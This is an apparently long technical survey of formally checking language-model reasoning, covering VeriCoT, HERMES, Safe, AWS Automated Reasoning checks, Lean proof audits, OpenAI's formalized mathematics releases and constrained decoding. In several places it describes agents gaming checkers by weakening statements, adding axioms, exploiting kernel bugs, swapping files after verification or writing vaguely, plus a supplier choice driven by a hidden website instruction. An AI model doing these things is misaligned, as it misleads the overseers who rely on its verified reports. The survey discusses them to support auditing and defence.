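Feng and colleagues say that a pass strongly predicts a correct answer. The ProofWriter results support this, but the BioASQ and SARA results are much weaker evidence. Only about 86 BioASQ chains passed, so a difference of four percentage points could easily be chance. On SARA, the difference is eight points, but only about 56 chains passed. The ProofWriter test set left out every question whose answer is "unknown", so the experiment did not cover cases like Alice and Diana.

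These figures concern answers, so they don't show how often VeriCoT accepts an invalid step or rejects a valid one. Measuring this would require people to label the steps.

Premise search accounts for nearly all the coverage. Without it, the share of chains that passed fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Most passing chains therefore rely on premises that a language model proposed.

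Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure, but the other labels also occurred. One biomedical chain concluded that certain pores in cell membranes let large drug molecules through. An earlier step had limited the pores to molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and a commonsense premise put the drug molecules above that weight, so Z3 found a contradiction. A tax chain failed because the software could not express the remark "there might be jurisdictional implications" in SMT-LIB, even though the remark had no bearing on the answer.

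Feng and colleagues also had the model use the reports to revise the failed chains. The pass rate rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy changed little, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on SARA. The revisions seem mostly to have made chains easier to verify without changing their answers. In the tax example, the model deleted the remark about jurisdiction.

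### Checking while the model reasons

VeriCoT's feedback arrives after the chain is complete. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, give the model a tool that it can call in the middle of a mathematical argument. The instructions tell the model to submit every critical step, in English, with the assumptions that the step needs. Generation pauses while the tool does the following:

1. A translation model with 8 billion parameters writes the step as a Lean theorem without a proof. Lean must accept the statement as well-formed.
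2. A model translates the Lean statement back into English, and the reasoning model judges whether the result is equivalent to the original step. If either test fails, the translator tries again, up to four times in all.
3. A prover model, also with 8 billion parameters, tries to prove both the theorem and its negation, with up to four attempts. Lean checks each proof.
4. The tool returns "correct" if Lean accepts a proof, "incorrect" if it accepts a proof of the negation, and "verification failure" otherwise.

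In one step of a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model wrote that n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9) only when n is 1, 11 or 37, and that these numbers add up to 49. The Lean theorem states that the set of positive integers with this property equals {1, 11, 37} and that 1 + 11 + 37 = 49, with an earlier divisibility result as a hypothesis. This step covers nearly the whole problem because the size of each submitted step is left to the model.

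The back-translation test catches a translator that drops a condition or proves something else. It is less likely to catch differences that the English wording doesn't show, such as whether a variable stands for a real number or a natural number. Human annotators compared a sample of translations with the original steps and judged 86% accurate on MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, and 80% on AIME.

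A mistranslation can also affect later proofs. HERMES stores each verified step as an English sentence and retrieves the three most relevant ones as hypotheses for later theorems. If the Lean theorem was weaker than the sentence, later proofs can assume a claim that Lean has not proved.

Ospanov and colleagues compared HERMES with a single plain chain of thought on four benchmarks. CollegeMath covers university courses, and HARDMath2 covers applied mathematics at graduate level. The table gives the percentage of right answers without and with the tool:

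| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | CollegeMath | HARDMath2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8 → 91.2 | 20.0 → 30.0 | 69.1 → 73.0 | 4.3 → 6.6 |
| o3-mini | 95.8 → 97.2 | 63.3 → 86.7 | 75.2 → 78.9 | 23.2 → 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8 → 98.4 | 50.0 → 70.0 | 79.8 → 83.3 | 25.6 → 33.6 |

The improvement of up to 40% that Ospanov and colleagues report is relative, and refers to a rise from 50% to 70% on AIME, or six more problems out of 30. But the gain held up over five runs, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 49.3% without the tool and 74.7% with it. All methods were limited to 8,192 tokens per problem, which is tight for models that write long chains of reasoning, so the gains might be smaller with a higher limit.

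Much of the benefit depended on having several attempts at each translation. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 30.3% of HARDMath2 with four translation attempts, but between 15% and 17% with one, regardless of the number of proof attempts. Judging from Ospanov and colleagues' counts by topic, the same model solved about 23% without the tool. A checker with an unreliable translator can therefore be worse than no checker, perhaps because the model abandons good steps that the tool fails to confirm.

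### Choosing among finished chains

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, also translate mathematical steps into Lean, but they use the results to choose among complete solutions. A model writes five chains for a problem. GPT-4o then turns each step into a theorem whose truth would justify that step. If the chain transforms one inequality into another, for example, the first becomes the hypothesis and the second the goal. A prover model gets up to 16 attempts. Each step ends in one of four states:

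- It needs no verification, for example because it repeats the question.
- The translation failed.
- The prover found a proof.
- The translation succeeded, but the prover found no proof.

The last state is ambiguous because the step or its translation may be wrong, or the prover may have missed a proof. HERMES can separate some of these cases by trying to prove the negation. Safe does not do this. Instead, Liu and colleagues train a tiny neural network to predict from the sequence of states whether the chain's answer is right. They combine its score with that of a process reward model, a larger network that scores the steps' text, and pick the chain with the highest total.

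The selected chain can thus contain steps without proofs, and the score is a statistical estimate. The Lean proofs still give a reader evidence for individual steps. Their effect on accuracy was small once a process reward model was available, as the results for MATH-500 show:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 49.1% | 76.9% |
| Best of five, chosen by the best process reward model | 58.1% | 79.8% |
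| Best of five, chosen by Safe | 60.0% | 80.4% |
| At least one of the five chains correct | 70.8% | 87.8% |

The last row is the upper limit for any method that chooses among finished chains. For Llama 3.1, all five chains were wrong on 29% of the problems, so there was no right answer to choose. Checking during reasoning can still lead to a right answer on such problems, because it can flag an error before the model builds the rest of the argument on it.

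Ospanov and colleagues compared HERMES with a version of Safe that used the same translator and prover. Averaged over five runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, this version of Safe scored 52.7% on AIME and HERMES scored 74.7%, so better Lean tools alone don't explain HERMES's advantage.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Liu and colleagues estimate that Safe needs four to eight times as many model queries per step as a process reward model. HERMES used about as many reasoning tokens as one plain chain. It used a quarter to a sixth as many as the methods that choose among five chains, mostly because it writes only one. These token counts exclude the translator and prover, but Ospanov and colleagues estimate that total computation stayed close to that of a plain chain even with both included.

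Checking afterwards has practical advantages too. Software can check all the steps of a finished chain in parallel, whereas HERMES makes the model wait at each call. Checking afterwards can also cover every step, while HERMES covers only the steps that the model submits. DeepSeek-V3.2 submitted 5.5 per problem on MATH-500 and 10.4 on AIME. On Qwen3-8B, selecting from finished chains overtook HERMES once there were 20 or more to choose from, but it used about 28 times as many tokens.

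### When the translation fails

A failed translation is not evidence that a step is wrong, but the software still has to decide how to treat the step. Chen, Cao and Pan (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, use Z3 to check chains about logic puzzles. They count a step as correct if the verifier reaches no conclusion, which is the opposite of VeriCoT's rule.

| Method | When it checks | Effect of a failed translation |
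|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT | After the chain | The whole chain fails |
| Chen and colleagues | After the chain | The step counts as correct |
| Safe | After five chains | The failure is one input to the chain's score |
| HERMES | During the chain | The model decides whether to continue, check the step itself or try another approach |

VeriCoT's rule rejects many good chains, as the tax example shows. Chen and colleagues' rule accepts unchecked steps, and because their solver succeeded in only about 72% of cases, more than a quarter of the verdicts may have been passes by default. Under this rule, a model could avoid the checker by learning to write vaguely. HERMES reports the failure separately, which keeps "unchecked" distinct from "wrong" but lets the model being checked decide what to do. Developers must also choose how to treat unchecked steps when they train a model on chains with such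 checks built in.

Translations of research mathematics into Lean usually fail, because Lean's library lacks many of the definitions. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) keep the structure of a formal proof but write it in ordinary language. A language model rewrites a proof as modules, each with premises P, a conclusion c and an argument π. Each module resembles the proof-carrying step of Zhang and colleagues, but with a written argument instead of the rule's name. A language model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module uses are correct.

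In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly treated this as implying that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The two statements are easy to confuse when they are far apart in a long proof. The rewritten module puts them side by side, and the model found the error.

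Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its reports matched one of them. When GPT-5.5 read the original proofs directly, it found 54% with similar precision, a difference of only about three errors. On 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

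Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up the guarantee of correctness, since a language model replaces the proof checker.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Another way to reduce failed translations is to limit the subject matter. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a checker that does this. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it validates text against policies the customer defines. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a policy as a set of formal rules, a list of variables and, optionally, custom types. A shop might declare a variable for the number of days since purchase and write a rule that allows refunds within 30 days. The customer supplies the published policy that ordinary language otherwise lacks, and fixes the vocabulary before anyone asks a question.

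A language model still has to translate each question and answer into these variables. AWS recommends testing the rules with generated scenarios and, separately, the translation with sample questions and answers. Customers can also set a confidence threshold for the translation. If confidence falls below it, the system returns "translation ambiguous" instead of a verdict, as AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains.

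The possible findings in AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* include valid, invalid, satisfiable and impossible. "Satisfiable" is the usual solver term for statements that can be true together, such as "Diana is above Bob" and its premises. "Impossible" means that the premises or the policy's rules contradict each other. Contradictory premises entail everything, so a simpler checker would accept any answer, which makes this case important to report.

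AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding* describes the claims in a valid finding as "definitively true" and implied by the premises. The logic shows only that the premises imply the claims. If the shop's actual limit is 14 days but the policy mistakenly lists 30, an answer that promises a refund on day 20 will be valid but false. A valid answer can also be false if the translator misreads a date in the customer's question.

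These are the vendor's descriptions of its own design, and they don't measure how often a valid finding is wrong. VeriCoT's results don't measure this either. Although seven of its eight authors worked at AWS, they tested a research method that gathers premises as it goes, with no policy written in advance. An independent test would need real policies, real customer questions and people to label the correct answers, and would have to count errors in the rules separately from errors in translation.

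## What an accepted proof guarantees

Behind AWS's phrase "definitively true" is a short argument: the checker accepted the proof, so the answer is right. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The checker is sound.
2. The proof uses no forbidden axiom, and no placeholder where an argument should be.
3. The formal statement means the same as the question.
4. The assumptions in the statement are true.
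5. The text that the reader receives is the text that the checker accepted.

The answer is right if all five hold. If any fails, it may still be right, but the proof is no longer a reason to believe it.

A proof assistant can settle only part of this. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, describe an agent that translates research mathematics into Lean, theorem and proof together. They list four properties of a good translation:

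| Property | Meaning | Who establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Type-correctness | Lean accepts the theorem and its proof | Lean |
| Completeness | The proof contains no placeholders | Lean |
| Semantic correctness | The Lean theorem is the original theorem, with no assumptions added and no conditions dropped | A judge |
| Proof faithfulness | The Lean proof follows the strategy of the original proof | A judge |

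The judge can be a person or a language model. Jana and colleagues, citing Church and Turing, argue that a judge is necessary because the comparison is undecidable, but the ambiguity of English is a more basic obstacle. Their "proof faithfulness" is a relation between two texts and does not measure whether a chain of thought reflects the model's computation.

### A second kernel

Lean's kernel is a program, and it could contain a bug that lets a false theorem through. A mathematician who wants to prove a true theorem is unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but a model that submits thousands of attempts and earns a reward for each acceptance is more likely to find one.

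The usual safeguard is to check the finished proof again with a separately written kernel. The tool lean4export writes out the full proof, and nanoda, the second kernel, checks it. A program called the comparator then confirms that the submission proves the trusted version of the statement and not some variant.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports results for coding agents on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of proofs about software. An independent checker judged some of the proofs from seven configurations and accepted between 89% and 100% of those it judged. In one configuration with GPT-5.6 Sol, it accepted 63 of 69.

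Some of the rejected proofs may be of true theorems, since an independent checker can also reject a proof because it uses an axiom the checker does not allow, or because the checker runs out of memory. The counts don't separate these cases. A second kernel also implements the same logic as the first, so neither would catch a contradiction in that logic. Still, for a user who runs a second kernel, soundness is probably the best supported of the five premises.

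### Auditing axioms and placeholders

Lean allows its users to leave gaps. The word `sorry` can stand in for any proof, so the following line compiles, with a warning:

`theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry`

Such gaps are useful while someone is working on a long proof. To find them afterwards, the user can run `#print axioms wrong`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. Here the list contains `sorryAx`, the axiom behind the placeholder. A text search for "sorry" would also find this gap, but it would miss one in an imported file.

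Lwin's strict audit permits three axioms, all of them standard in Lean:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one element, a proof may pick an element from it.
- `Quot.sound`: if a definition groups objects into classes, related objects give the same class.

Anything else on the list needs an explanation. An agent could declare the theorem as an axiom and cite it, and the kernel would accept the result because the theorem does follow from the axiom. Another suspicious entry comes from `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a statement by running compiled code and records the outcome as an axiom. The compiler, a large program, then becomes part of the trusted base. Jana and colleagues reject such proofs, as does Lwin, whose verifier also rejects instructions that make the compiled version of a function differ from the definition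 the kernel uses.

These precautions noticeably lower scores. VeriSoftBench's rule allows dependencies that the strict audit forbids, because some of the software projects contain lemmas with gaps or native evaluation. In every configuration that Lwin audited, between 4 and 12 of the 100 tasks passed the benchmark's rule but failed the strict one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 5, solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's rule and 89 under the strict rule. The agent may have done nothing wrong in the other 11, but those proofs establish their theorems only if somebody else's unproved lemma, or the compiler's output, is correct.

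A "sorry" count of zero in a Lean repository shows only that the word doesn't appear in the files. It doesn't rule out an added axiom or show that the formal statements are the right ones. When OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten mathematical results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported a zero count and took it to mean that every step was fully verified. The ten results may well pass a full audit, but that audit would also have to check the axioms and the statements.

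### A provable translation with the wrong meaning

The sentence "some penguins can fly" is false, but a plausible translation of it is easy to prove. The usual translation of "all penguins can fly" is "for every x, if x is a penguin, then x can fly". A translator who follows the same pattern for "some" gets:

*There is an x such that, if x is a penguin, then x can fly.*

Let Fido be a dog. An "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic, so "if Fido is a penguin, then Fido can fly" is true. Fido is therefore the x that the formula requires, and Lean accepts this proof:

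`theorem t (h : ¬ Penguin fido) : ∃ x, Penguin x → CanFly x := ⟨fido, fun hp => absurd hp h⟩`

The checker is sound here, the proof uses no forbidden axioms, and the only assumption, that Fido is not a penguin, is true. But the formula doesn't mean what the sentence means. The right translation replaces the "if" with an "and", giving "there is an x such that x is a penguin *and* x can fly". Adding the premise that no penguin can fly exposes the mistake, because the right translation becomes refutable while the wrong one still has the same proof.

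Compiling can't reveal such an error because Lean never receives the English sentence. It checks whether the formula is well formed and whether the proof proves it, and both translations are well formed. Retrying makes the problem worse. An agent that can change the statement as well as the proof, and keeps rewriting until Lean accepts the result, will tend to end up with statements that are easy to prove. Dropping a difficult condition often makes a statement easy to prove.

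### How often translations go wrong

Jana and colleagues measured the gap between compiling and preserving the meaning on 771 theorems. Most of these came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and the rest from a textbook. Every system had four attempts at each theorem. Two language models judged each Lean theorem against the Mizar original, and also compared an English back-translation with the English source. All four comparisons had to succeed. The table gives the percentage of theorems for which at least one attempt met the criterion:

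| System | Compiled | Compiled and kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, single response | 89.4% | 23.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent in Claude Code with Opus 5 | 100.0% | 72.6% |
| AIProver in Claude Code with Opus 5 | 100.0% | 79.8% |

The best system was Jana and colleagues' own. It produced compiling code for every theorem, but for one theorem in five the judges accepted none of its translations. The exact percentages are uncertain because the judges are language models. Requiring four agreements probably makes the test strict, and some correct translations may have failed it.

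Jana and colleagues also cite ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level examples. The best agent produced statements that compiled for 61.8%, but only 11.2% matched the original. Human annotators found far fewer errors in HERMES's translations of competition mathematics. Unlike much research mathematics, competition problems mostly use notions that Lean's library already defines.

The two rates can also change by very different amounts, or in opposite directions. In *PROOFBRIDGE*, Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to translate competition problems using similar examples as a guide. Its semantic correctness was 31 percentage points higher than the starting model's, but its type-correctness was less than 2 points higher. One training stage of AIProver raised the compile rate from 18.4% to 29.3%, while the share of theorems with a complete and semantically correct proof fell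 from 3.0% to 1.4%.

### Testing the meaning of a formal statement

If someone has already written a correct formal version, a program can compare the candidate with it. During AIProver's training, software tries to prove in Lean that each statement implies the other. If it proves both implications, the statements are equivalent, and if it proves only one, the statement that implies the other is at least as strong.

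Proving two formal statements equivalent shows less than it seems to, because any two provable theorems imply each other. With enough effort, a prover could show that "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to Fermat's last theorem by proving both. The test is informative only when the automation is too weak to prove the statements outright, so it works better for hard theorems than for easy ones. It can also miss an equivalence that exists, and someone still has to judge whether the reference formalization matches the English statement.

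Jana and colleagues use the result as part of the training reward. An unfinished proof of the right theorem receives 0.50, more than the 0.30 for a finished proof of the wrong theorem. If the reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the proof, a finished proof of the wrong theorem would count as a full success.

For new statements, people have to read the formula to check that it matches the original problem. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 321 advanced problems this way. A language model drafted each Lean statement and corrected it until it compiled. Then another model and a human expert compared its meaning with the original, and a second expert reviewed the result. Twenty-three problems have no Lean statement because Lean's mathematical library lacked the necessary definitions.

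Yuan and colleagues also tested language models on "junk theorems", snippets of Lean that compile but mislead the reader. The models could often explain what the code meant, yet wrongly predicted that Lean would reject it. This supports using Lean to decide whether code is accepted and models to compare meaning.

A theorem's meaning depends on definitions outside its statement, so reading the statement alone isn't enough to know what was proved. In Lean's library, `IsGreatest` means that an element belongs to a set and nothing in the set exceeds it. Lwin describes how, if a file redefined `IsGreatest` to require only membership, the false statement that 7 is the greatest element of {3, 7, 10} would become provable without any change to its text. Lwin's verifier therefore rejects any new definition that changes what a name in the target statement refers to.

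The best protection is for a person to set the statement before the model starts on the proof. When Anthropic's Claude formalized Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians supplied the target statements, according to Jana and colleagues. Claude produced six billion output tokens over eleven days, far more than anyone could review, but a reader can compare a short target statement with the familiar theorem. This works less well when the statement needs dozens of new definitions. Jana and colleagues also cite an expert review which found that Claude was good at local proof repairs but wrote poor definitions.

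### Assumptions that are false or impossible

Whoever applies a theorem has to establish that its hypotheses are true in the case at hand. In the shop example, a hypothesis was false because the policy listed the wrong refund limit.

Some theorems have hypotheses that can never all be true. If n is an even prime greater than 2, Lean will accept a proof that n = 17 and also a proof that n ≠ 17, because no such n exists. A small mistake in translating a condition can make a theorem vacuous in this way. An example that satisfies all the hypotheses rules this out, but it doesn't prove that the hypotheses are true where someone wants to use the theorem.

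Lwin's framework looks for these faults with a *fresh reviewer*, a new language model session that receives the task and the finished proof but not the first agent's transcript. The reviewer recompiles the proof and checks for weakened statements, unsupported assumptions and empty or circular constructions. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, it approved 662 proofs in the first round and the other 10 in the second. The average cost per problem was $4.72, including $1.20 for the review. The reviewer's approval is still a language model's judgment, and it may accept an assumption that the first agent also wrongly accepted.

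### The checked text and the delivered text

An agent can change its file after the check, or submit one version and leave another on disk. Lwin had to deal with older runs in which the final file differed from the submitted one. The framework now computes a *digest*, a short fingerprint that changes when anything in the file changes. It accepts a proof only if the verifier's result, the reviewer's approval and the stored file all have the same digest.

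A digest can't show that a Lean file matches a paper in English. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. A Lean proof accompanied the paper. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

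If Hansen is right, the Lean proof supports the main theorem but not the argument printed in the paper. A mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's lemmas would have to check it by hand, because the Lean proof may not contain it. Checking by hand is hard. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes a dense 166-page manuscript that mathematicians believe is correct but have learned very little from.

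Translation can also hide an error in the prose proof. Jana and colleagues cite FaithformBench, which found that when systems translate a proof into Lean, they often repair invalid steps without reporting the change. Lean then accepts the repaired proof even though the original is still wrong.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, a month after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only some of the results were formalized, and OpenAI warned that those without a Lean proof could contain errors.

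Estimates of how much Lean has checked vary with the date and with whether they count problems or main results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems at release, or 34%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reported that about 42% of the main results had been formalized by late November.

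The first errors emerged within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims, and clarify hypotheses and dependencies. It found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

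*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. A formal proof would very likely have caught the sign error, since a kernel does not accept a step with the wrong sign. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the formalized results are more reliable. All three resulted from a single mistake, and about two thirds of the problems had no Lean code at release, so a mistake in a family chosen at random would have affected an unformalized one about two times in three. A better comparison would sort the 14 revisions by whether a Lean proof existed and by whether the revision changed the theorem or only the text around it.

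Mathematicians have reviewed only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the manuscripts that haven't been formalized, which are the majority. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

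Townsend's proposal would have helped reviewers set priorities. For a formalized result, they could skip most of the proof and concentrate on the Lean statement, its definitions, the list of axioms and the match with the paper. For an unformalized result, they have to read everything, and many of the papers run to more than 100 pages. But the Navier–Stokes mismatch shows that checking even the shorter list takes real work. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes Lean proof with its paper on 8 September, and Hansen's team reported the mismatch four weeks later.

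### A valid proof and the model's reasons

None of the five premises concerns how the model found its answer. A model can guess an answer, recognize a familiar problem or copy from a source, and then write a valid proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that formalization and verification took another 17. The Lean proof came afterwards, and it may follow a different route from the paper's if OpenAI is right that there are two distinct proofs.

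The validity of a proof does not depend on how the model found it. Similarly, a host can safely run a packet filter without knowing who wrote it, as long as it has checked the filter's safety proof. For establishing the theorem, an unfaithful chain of thought with a valid proof would be worth more than a faithful one with an invalid step.

How a proof was found matters for credit. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denies this. The Lean proof would be equally valid in either case, so it can't settle the dispute. How a proof was found also matters when a benchmark is supposed to measure ability, because a copied proof passes the checker as easily as an original one.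 Lwin's framework therefore keeps reference solutions out of the agent's reach and flags proofs that resemble them.

An accepted proof shows that a model's choice meets the stated requirements, but not why the model made it. This limit matters most to someone monitoring the model's motives. Suppose a company asks a model to choose a supplier, and three suppliers meet the written requirements. The model picks one and attaches a proof that this supplier meets them. The proof would be just as valid if the model had picked that supplier because of a hidden instruction on the supplier's website. To find out why the model rejected the other two, the company has to experiment on the model, for instance by removing the website from its input and checking whether the choice changes.

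## How constrained generation works and how it shifts probabilities

The checkers described so far accept or reject text that a model has already written. Constrained decoding rules out forbidden tokens before the model samples each token, so any text the model finishes satisfies the rule. This also changes how likely each permitted text is, and can make a text that was unlikely without the constraint the most common output.

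### From a rule to a mask

Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, describe three steps that software repeats for every token:

1. Build a *mask*, which lists the tokens that the rule permits next.
2. Set the probability of every other token to zero and draw a token from the rest.
3. Use the new token to update the state of the rule.

The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software divides each of them by their sum. Let P(t | u) be the model's probability for token t after the text u, and let A(u) be the set of permitted tokens. Then

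Z(u) = Σ P(t | u), summed over the tokens t in A(u)

P_mask(t | u) = P(t | u) / Z(u) if t is in A(u), and 0 otherwise

Z(u) is the total probability that the model assigns to permitted tokens before the constraint takes effect. In the penguin example, the model gave "can" a probability of 0.6, so a rule that permits only "can" gives Z = 0.6 and raises the probability of "can" to 1.

For a simple rule, the state is a position in a *finite automaton*, a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. The rule "exactly four letters" uses five states, one for each letter count from zero to four. Software can compile any regular expression, a type of pattern used in text search, into such an automaton. A fixed number of states isn't enough to match brackets that can be nested to any depth. Programming languages and JSON, a common data format, allow such nesting, so the software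 adds a stack that records which brackets are open, or it uses a parser. The parser in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) takes a grammar and the text so far and returns the permitted next tokens.

Masking needs the model's probabilities at every step. If a provider doesn't reveal them, only the provider can apply a mask.

### Tokens and unfinished text

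The rules for constrained generation are written in terms of characters, but a model generates tokens, which often don't match the units in those rules. In the function call `foo(x="bar")`, a parser separates the name `x`, the equals sign and the quoted string. A language model may have a single token for `x="`, which contains a name, an operator and the start of a string. The same text can also be split into tokens in several ways. For example, a model might write "foo" as one token or as "f" followed by "oo". Koo and colleagues warn that forcing the model's tokens to line up with the grammar's units can make the output worse.

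Their solution is to convert the automaton into one that reads whole tokens. For each state and each token, the software follows the token's characters along the arrows. If it can follow all of them, it adds an arrow for the whole token, from the state where the token starts to the state where it ends. The software does this once in advance, so during generation it only has to look up the arrows that leave the current state.

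A mask must also account for whether the text can still be completed. Suppose an output may have at most 20 characters and must close every bracket it opens. A model that starts with eleven opening brackets has not yet broken the rule, but closing them would bring the length to 22, so the mask must forbid the eleventh. Without a length limit, the mask never has to forbid an opening bracket, and the model could go on opening them forever. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as a way in which masking can fail to terminate. In practice, a token limit would cut the output off, and the truncated text would break the rule because some brackets would still be open.

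Fast algorithms can decide whether a text is the beginning of something a grammar accepts. No general method can do this for a rule such as "the finished program passes this test". Software can reject partial programs that have already failed, but it will let through some that have no valid completion.

### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, sort constraints by what they restrict. Their experiments include problems from AIME, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, and these show the difference:

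- A *format constraint* requires a JSON object with a field named "answer", which can contain any text. The answer "about forty" passes.
- A *validity constraint* requires the answer to be an integer from 0 to 999. "About forty" fails, but every wrong integer in the range passes.
- A *reasoning constraint* applies to the text before the answer. Nguyen and colleagues made models begin with "Let's think step by step".

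Software enforces all of these constraints with the same kind of mask, but writing each one requires different knowledge. To write a format constraint, a developer only has to know what the receiving program can read. A validity constraint has to be true of every correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues permitted only non-negative integers for the school problems in GSM8K, a rule that would make the right answer impossible in a problem where something costs $2.50. To write a reasoning constraint, a developer needs to know which lines of reasoning lead to correct answers, and often nobody does. When the problem is formal enough, rules of logic can serve as the reasoning constraint.

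### Why masking never makes a permitted string less likely

Let Y be a complete string of tokens s₁, s₂, …, s_T that satisfies the rule, and let Z_t be the share of probability on permitted tokens just before s_t. Masking divides the probability of each token by the Z at that position, so the probability of the whole string becomes

P_mask(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z_t is greater than 0 and at most 1, and so is their product. Dividing by it can't make a number smaller, so

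P_mask(Y) ≥ P(Y)

The two sides are equal only if the mask never removes a token that the model might have written along the way. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to the correct answer. If the rule permits that answer, masking either raises its probability or leaves it unchanged.

The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay fixed. Developers who want JSON usually ask for it in the prompt, and changing the prompt changes the model's probabilities before any masking begins. If the mask also covers the reasoning, the model may reason differently before it answers. The inequality still holds for each permitted combination of reasoning and answer, including those with wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the overall effect on correctness is then indeterminate, so only experiments can settle it.

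The proof is also about one string, although a correct answer can be written in several ways. Suppose the right answer is one half, and a model writes "1/2" with probability 0.5, "0.5" with probability 0.3 and the wrong answer "0.2" with probability 0.2, each as a single token for simplicity. A rule that permits only decimals removes "1/2", and rescaling gives "0.5" a probability of 0.6 and "0.2" a probability of 0.4. The string "0.5" has become twice as likely, but the chance of a right answer has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this case by counting an answer in the wrong format as incorrect. By that standard, the mask raises the chance of a right answer from 0.3 to 0.6. That standard is reasonable if the answer goes to a program that can't read fractions, but not if it goes to a person.

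### How masking can reverse the model's preferences

Constrained generation can raise the probability of every permitted string and still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4. *x* follows *a* with probability 0.05 and follows *b* with probability 0.9. The rule requires the string to end in *x*.

| | ax | bx |
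|---|---|---|
| Probability without the rule | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Product of the Z values | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Probability with masking | 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.60 | 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.40 |
| Model's distribution conditioned on the rule | 0.03 / 0.39 ≈ 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.39 ≈ 0.92 |

The mask permits both *a* and *b* at the first position, because *x* can follow either. At the second position it permits only *x*. The first draw therefore determines the result, even though the model would almost never write *x* after *a* without the mask. Masking makes *ax* 20 times as likely and *bx* only 1.1 times as likely.

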